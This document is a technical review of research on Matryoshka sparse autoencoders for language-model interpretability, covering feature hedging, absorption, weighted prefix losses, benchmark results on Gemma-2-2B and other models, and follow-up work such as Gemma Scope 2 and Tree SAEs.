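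Features don't have to be parent and child for the latent to mix them. With a weaker positive correlation, the latent still mixes them unless the sparsity penalty is strong enough. With a negative correlation, it acquires a negative component of the other feature, and the penalty doesn't help. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features in these merely correlated cases. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE also mixes correlated features when its L0, the number of latents active at once, is too low. Widening the first prefix may therefore not be enough if too few of its latents can fire together.

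Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should change along the new latent's direction. They measured how much of the change lay in the new latents' directions, beyond what random directions would give. They tested Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. The score was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, and it never reached zero.

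They also added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to links to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

These measurements support the claim that hedging occurs in ordinary narrow SAEs. They apply to Matryoshka SAEs only if a short prefix behaves like a narrow SAE of the same size. The toy models support this assumption, and in the forum post's Matryoshka SAE for Nabeshima's 20 features, all three parent latents contained parts of their children. In a language model, hedging in the early latents could still be weaker, because they are also part of the longer prefixes.

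*HiPACE* assumes that the smallest prefix points along the parent, but doesn't test this. In its model of the data, each of $K$ children can occur independently, and each child brings the parent with it. The one-latent calculation gives the best first direction a cosine with the parent of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2/K}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the length of the child's own component. This is 0.82 for two children with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.95 for ten. The assumption is therefore a good approximation for large families and a poor one for small families.

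*HiPACE* also says that hedging can't explain its results on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, because the latents it examined had a median cosine of 0.94 between their encoder and decoder vectors. It treats hedging as a mismatch between the two vectors. But in the account of Chanin and colleagues, hedging mixes the same features into both, so hedging would produce a high cosine, and finding one doesn't rule it out.

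### A different loss, or different weights

One reader of Nabeshima's post had suggested that the blending might come from squaring the error. *Feature Hedging*, the forum post, tried "snap loss", which trains with squared error at first and then switches to the error's unsquared length. This penalizes one large error less relative to many small ones, so ignoring the child can give a lower loss. Snap loss removed nearly all the blending from the Matryoshka toy model, but it failed when correlations were stronger or when the parent never occurred alone.

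Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B showed no clear difference between snap loss and squared error across five training runs per variant. The post concludes that hedging in real models is probably either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice.

The paper takes another approach, which sets absorption and hedging against each other. Absorption gives the parent latent's encoder a negative component of the child, and hedging gives it a positive one. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$:

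$$\sum_{m \in M} \beta_m \left( \|a - \hat a_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. Setting every weight to 1 gives a normal Matryoshka SAE, and setting every weight to 0 except the one for the full SAE gives an ordinary SAE.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on a parent that occurs with probability 0.25 and three children that each occur with probability 0.15 when the parent is present. The inner prefix contained only the parent latent. With a weight of 0 on that prefix, the SAE showed absorption. When only the inner prefix's loss trained the parent latent, which amounts to an infinite weight, the SAE showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect. They started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that the loss roughly preserves this solution, but not that training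 would find it from a random start.

The infinite-weight case may also explain why Bussmann and colleagues got worse results on most measures when they stopped the gradients between groups of latents. The early latents then train as a plain narrow SAE, with nothing to counteract hedging.

A single weight can't suit every child. When Chanin and colleagues changed the children's probabilities to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the best weight was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the parent latent contained a little of the most common child, and the rarest child caused slight absorption.

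Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 latents and five prefixes, the shortest containing 128 latents. Each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next longer one's, and they trained ten SAEs for each multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, outperformed both normal Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), while absorption remained low. Scores on spurious correlation removal (SCR) were better at higher multipliers, which they couldn't explain, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing.

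Chanin later criticised both removal scores, which makes that disagreement less important but also leaves only two of the three improvements. Those two, in sparse probing and feature splitting, still support giving the short prefixes somewhat less weight. This partly answers the post's question about how to weight the losses, although the best weights probably differ between latents, and Chanin and colleagues left learning them to future work.

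## Results on language models, from TinyStories to 2026

To see whether the method also helps on a language model, Nabeshima returned to the four-layer TinyStories model. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares vanilla and Matryoshka SAEs with 25,000 latents each, at L0s of 15, 30 and 60. Nabeshima trained them on 100 million tokens, a third of the TinyStories dataset. They cover attention block outputs, MLP outputs (MLPs are sublayers that process each token on its own), and the residual stream (the running sum that every block reads from and adds to).

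The clearest comparison uses the female-words latent from the 300-latent reference SAE. The closest latent in the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 30 has a correlation of 0.98 with it, while the closest latent in the vanilla SAE fires only on variants of "she". Bussmann and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE also has latents for "Lily" and "Sue", so it represents both the general concept and the specific names.

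Two latents can have a correlation of 0.98 even if one misses some of the tokens on which the other fires. Suppose a latent fires at constant strength on a small share of tokens, and its match fires on the same tokens except for a fraction $h$ of them. The correlation is then about $\sqrt{1-h}$, which is 0.98 when $h$ is 0.04. The match could therefore miss every occurrence of an uncommon name. Nabeshima found some apparent absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, though it seemed rarer than in the vanilla ones.

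### Agreement with small SAEs

To go beyond one example, Nabeshima measured how well each large SAE preserves the latents of the small reference SAEs. For each reference latent, the measure finds the latent in the large SAE whose activations correlate with it most strongly. The average of these best matches is the mean max correlation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(r_i, f_j)$$

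Here $r_i$ is the activation of reference latent $i$, $f_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ in the large SAE, and $n$ is the number of reference latents. At the same L0, Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than vanilla SAEs at all but two sites when the reference SAE was one of the smaller ones. The exceptions were the residual stream before the first block and the output of the first attention layer, both of which come before the model has done much processing.

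This is good evidence that a large Matryoshka SAE keeps what a small SAE finds, which was Nabeshima's aim. It is weaker evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts, because small SAEs have distortions too. The narrowest SAEs are the most prone to feature hedging, and a large SAE that copied their blended latents would score well. The 1,000-latent reference SAE has a hole at "Lily", so a large SAE would have to reproduce that hole to agree with it perfectly. Each Matryoshka prefix also trains on much the same objective as a small SAE, so some resemblance is likely whether or not the small SAE is right, and a test of correctness needs labels from outside the SAEs.

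Nabeshima also notes that the language model is tiny and was trained on only 300 million tokens, repeated three times, so the result needed checking on more realistic models and with more SAE training. Weak activations of Matryoshka latents sometimes seemed harder to interpret than those of vanilla latents. Small SAEs also had this problem to some extent, and Nabeshima didn't know whether more training would fix it. Nabeshima hadn't run RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an SAE has separate latents for a place's country and its continent. Absorption could plausibly occur there, since a country implies its continent.

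### The cost in reconstruction

At a fixed L0, the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the vanilla ones. They often did about as well as vanilla SAEs with 0.4 times as many latents (for example, 10,000 instead of 25,000).

Nabeshima argues that error at a fixed L0 is the wrong measure because absorption lowers L0, and lowers it more in deeper hierarchies. If "Lily" falls under "female name", which falls under "name", an SAE without absorption uses three latents where an SAE with absorption could use one. At the same L0, the SAE without absorption has fewer latents left for the rest of the sentence, so any method that removes absorption will tend to look worse on this measure.

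The argument explains why reconstruction should be somewhat worse, but it may not explain the whole difference. Early latents also have to work in many prefixes at once, which could worsen reconstruction independently of absorption. Nabeshima considered description length, proposed by Kola Ayonrinde and co-workers, a promising alternative to counting active latents. It measures the bits needed to communicate the SAE's activations. If the "Lily" latent fires only when the "female name" latent does, a code that uses this fact needs almost no extra bits to record that the general latent fired.

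### Two experiments on Gemma-2-2B

Bart Bussmann soon tested Matryoshka SAEs on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. In a comment on Nabeshima's post, he wrote that they greatly improved the first-letter absorption score, and he promised results within days. The results appeared in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. The joint ICML paper in July 2025 used a different layer and a larger dictionary, so its numbers do not replace the earlier ones.

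| | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, December 2024 | Bussmann and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Site in Gemma-2-2B | residual stream, layer 8 | residual stream, layer 12 |
| Latents | 36,864 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 500 million | 500 million |
| L0 | 32 | 40 |
| Absorption rate, Matryoshka | about 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Absorption rate, BatchTopK | about 0.29 | 0.49 |

In the first experiment, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda compared the five nested parts of one Matryoshka SAE with five separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same sizes and similar L0s. Absorption rose with size in the separate SAEs but stayed near 0.03 in the nested ones. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations less accurately, but at the largest sizes the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents better capture what the model uses for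 its predictions.

They also trained meta-SAEs, which are small SAEs that take another SAE's decoder vectors as input. If a meta-SAE can rebuild those vectors from a few common parts, the latents share a lot of information. At the largest size, meta-SAEs explained 55 percent of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder vectors and 42 percent in the Matryoshka ones. The lower figure is consistent with less absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, since an absorbed parent direction would appear in many child latents. The comparison doesn't show whether meta-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs find the same features, which Nabeshima had asked.

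In the joint paper, a broader test, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs with L0s from 20 to 320 and compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, using the same training data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. It explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, against 72 percent for BatchTopK, so it left about 7 percent more variance unexplained. At higher L0s, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

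The absorption results are the strongest evidence for the method on a language model, because the test doesn't rely on agreement with another SAE and the gap is large in both experiments. But the test covers only first letters.

### Other benchmarks and the chess result

Matryoshka SAEs beat all six alternatives on SCR and TPP, the two concept-removal tests, but Chanin has since criticized both scores, which makes these gains weaker evidence.

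Sparse probing gave less consistent results. In the December experiment, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK, and adding latents sometimes lowered the score. That was odd because the smaller dictionaries are subsets of the larger ones. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda suspected that the test's method for selecting latents was poor. In the joint paper, the test used 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and scored highest of all the designs at low L0s.

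Bussmann and colleagues also trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every measure, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. This supports Nabeshima's original argument for the method.

Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on a language model trained only on chess games. Chess is useful for testing SAEs because the true state of the board is known. The tests measured how well the latents could reconstruct the board and how closely they matched predefined board features. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the alternatives up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a lot for that model, and they give more weight to the Gemma results.

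That may explain the decline at high L0s, but not the lack of a benefit at low ones. The chess scores may depend mostly on specific facts, such as which piece is on which square, and an SAE with absorption can represent those too. Even so, the method didn't help on one of the few tests, apart from those using first letters, on a trained model where the answers are known.

### Are the later latents harder to interpret?

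Peter and Søgaard compared nesting with pruning, in which they kept only the latents of an ordinary TopK SAE with the highest average squared activation. They trained both kinds of SAE on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used. The Matryoshka SAE had nested sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents.

When both SAEs were cut down to the same number of latents, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations better. It also preserved more of the language model's predictive ability and more of the pattern of distances between activations. With all their latents, the two SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well.

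However, the ordinary SAE was easier to interpret. Peter and Søgaard had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activations. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Matryoshka latents scored lower on average than the ordinary SAE's, and their average score fell from 0.74 in the innermost group to 0.57 in the outermost.

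Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found weak evidence of this in their experiment. Early groups were slightly more interpretable than BatchTopK latents and later groups slightly less, but all the scores were between 0.84 and 0.88, and they thought the differences might be noise. They suggested that late latents are harder to explain because they have to work together with the early ones. The child latents in the toy model are an example, since they have to correct their parent's blending. In the joint paper, the average score for 1,000 latents was about the same as for BatchTopK.

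Scores like these are also poor at detecting the problem that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to fix. The SAEBench version tests each latent on passages where it fires, plus some random passages. A "female words" latent that skips "Sue" would lose points only if "Sue" appeared in the random passages. An ordinary SAE can therefore score highly even when its latents miss some of the words they should fire on. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that automated scores may miss what matters to human readers, and they leave tests with people to future work.

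### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 language models, released in December 2025 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025). The collection covers every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its largest SAEs have about a million latents. In its public announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind writes that the technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

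The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Nabeshima had asked whether the Matryoshka method would work with JumpReLU and with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several sites at once. Gemma Scope 2 shows that the method can be combined with JumpReLU at a large scale.

McDougall and colleagues used the ordering of the latents for a different purpose, to initialize a crosscoder, a model that spans several layers. They took a prefix of the latents from each single-layer SAE, which at first gave them many copies of the same concept from different layers. To avoid these duplicates, they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latent in each later layer.

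Google DeepMind's adoption of the method shows that an experienced team judged it worth the extra training compute, but adoption is weaker evidence than a benchmark. The same team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

*a bunch of matryoshka saes* is one of the smaller public releases. Its SAEs were trained on 750 million tokens, and the most frequent concepts are expected to be among the first 128 latents. One early latent for Gemma-2-2B responds, very noisily, to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. According to the post, such frequent latents may have avoided absorption but been "messed up by feature hedging" instead.

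### Different runs, different latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and can change between training runs and sparsity levels. An interpretation of one SAE may then be of little use for another.

Their solution is to train repeatedly and keep the latents selected consistently. After training a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the language model's next-token predictions. They select the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the total effect, freeze the encoder directions of those latents, and retrain everything else from scratch. The last two of seven rounds had 197 selected latents in common.

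As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling froze 197 random encoder directions instead. Use of the random latents fell toward zero during training, while the selected ones stayed in use. New SAEs built around the selected latents scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, especially absorption and RAVEL, the test Nabeshima hadn't run, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0s. The procedure makes the latents more consistent across runs but not identical, because it fixes only the direction each latent detects. The latent's threshold and decoder vector can still differ.

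### Do the latents form a hierarchy?

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Researchers must infer this afterwards, usually by checking whether one latent fires whenever another does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can give false pairs. In one example, a latent fires mainly on time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". The test therefore counts a latent for those two words as a more specific version of the time latent.

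The example comes from their own SAE, but it gives a practical reason to care about the weak activations that Nabeshima found hard to interpret. Nabeshima's tree viewer could produce the same error, because the cosine similarity it uses doesn't depend on how strongly the parent fires.

In a Tree SAE, each child latent has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent does. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs performed about equally well on absorption and feature splitting. To test the parent-child pairs, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for each child's concept and checked whether the decoder vectors of both parent and child were among the five closest to the probe's direction. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs. The test somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because their structure and training loss together encourage this alignment. Tree SAEs also have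 many dead latents, and some of their assigned pairs fail the test.

Grandien and colleagues looked for hierarchies in SAEs trained on image data. They linked a parent to a child when the parent usually fired alongside the child, and then examined the resulting graph. Their comparison includes two Matryoshka designs. One nests dictionary sizes, as Bussmann and colleagues do, and the other nests sparsity levels, so that the SAE has to reconstruct well with different numbers of active latents. The results for CLIP, a model that connects images with text, were:

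| | Ordinary TopK | Nested dictionary sizes | Nested sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the graph | 2,120 | 1,012 | 3,341 |
| Parents with their children | 225 | 99 | 1,372 |
| Latents at the third level or deeper | 80 | 2 | 1,147 |

With nested dictionary sizes, the linked latents were mostly abstract, and children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. Nesting sparsity levels gave a deeper graph in which general latents fired together with specific ones more often. The graph includes only pairs in which the parent usually fires with the child, so it leaves out most absorbed pairs and measures the quality of the hierarchy that remains. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Bussmann's argument that a loss over active latents protects less well against absorption. The measure of specificity also relies on image similarity,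 which may not carry over to text.

Grandien and colleagues also describe a milder problem, which they call soft absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the cases in which a parent latent fails to fire, but the parent still tends to fire more weakly when its child fires more strongly. Partial absorption would produce this pattern. In the earlier calculation, the parent latent's encoder was $p - \delta c$. If the child feature has strength $m$, the input is $p + mc$ and the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta m$, which falls as $m$ rises. A benchmark that only counts missing activations can fail to detect this weakening. Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing it may require looser sparsity constraints, because an SAE with more active latents and a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without that hierarchy.
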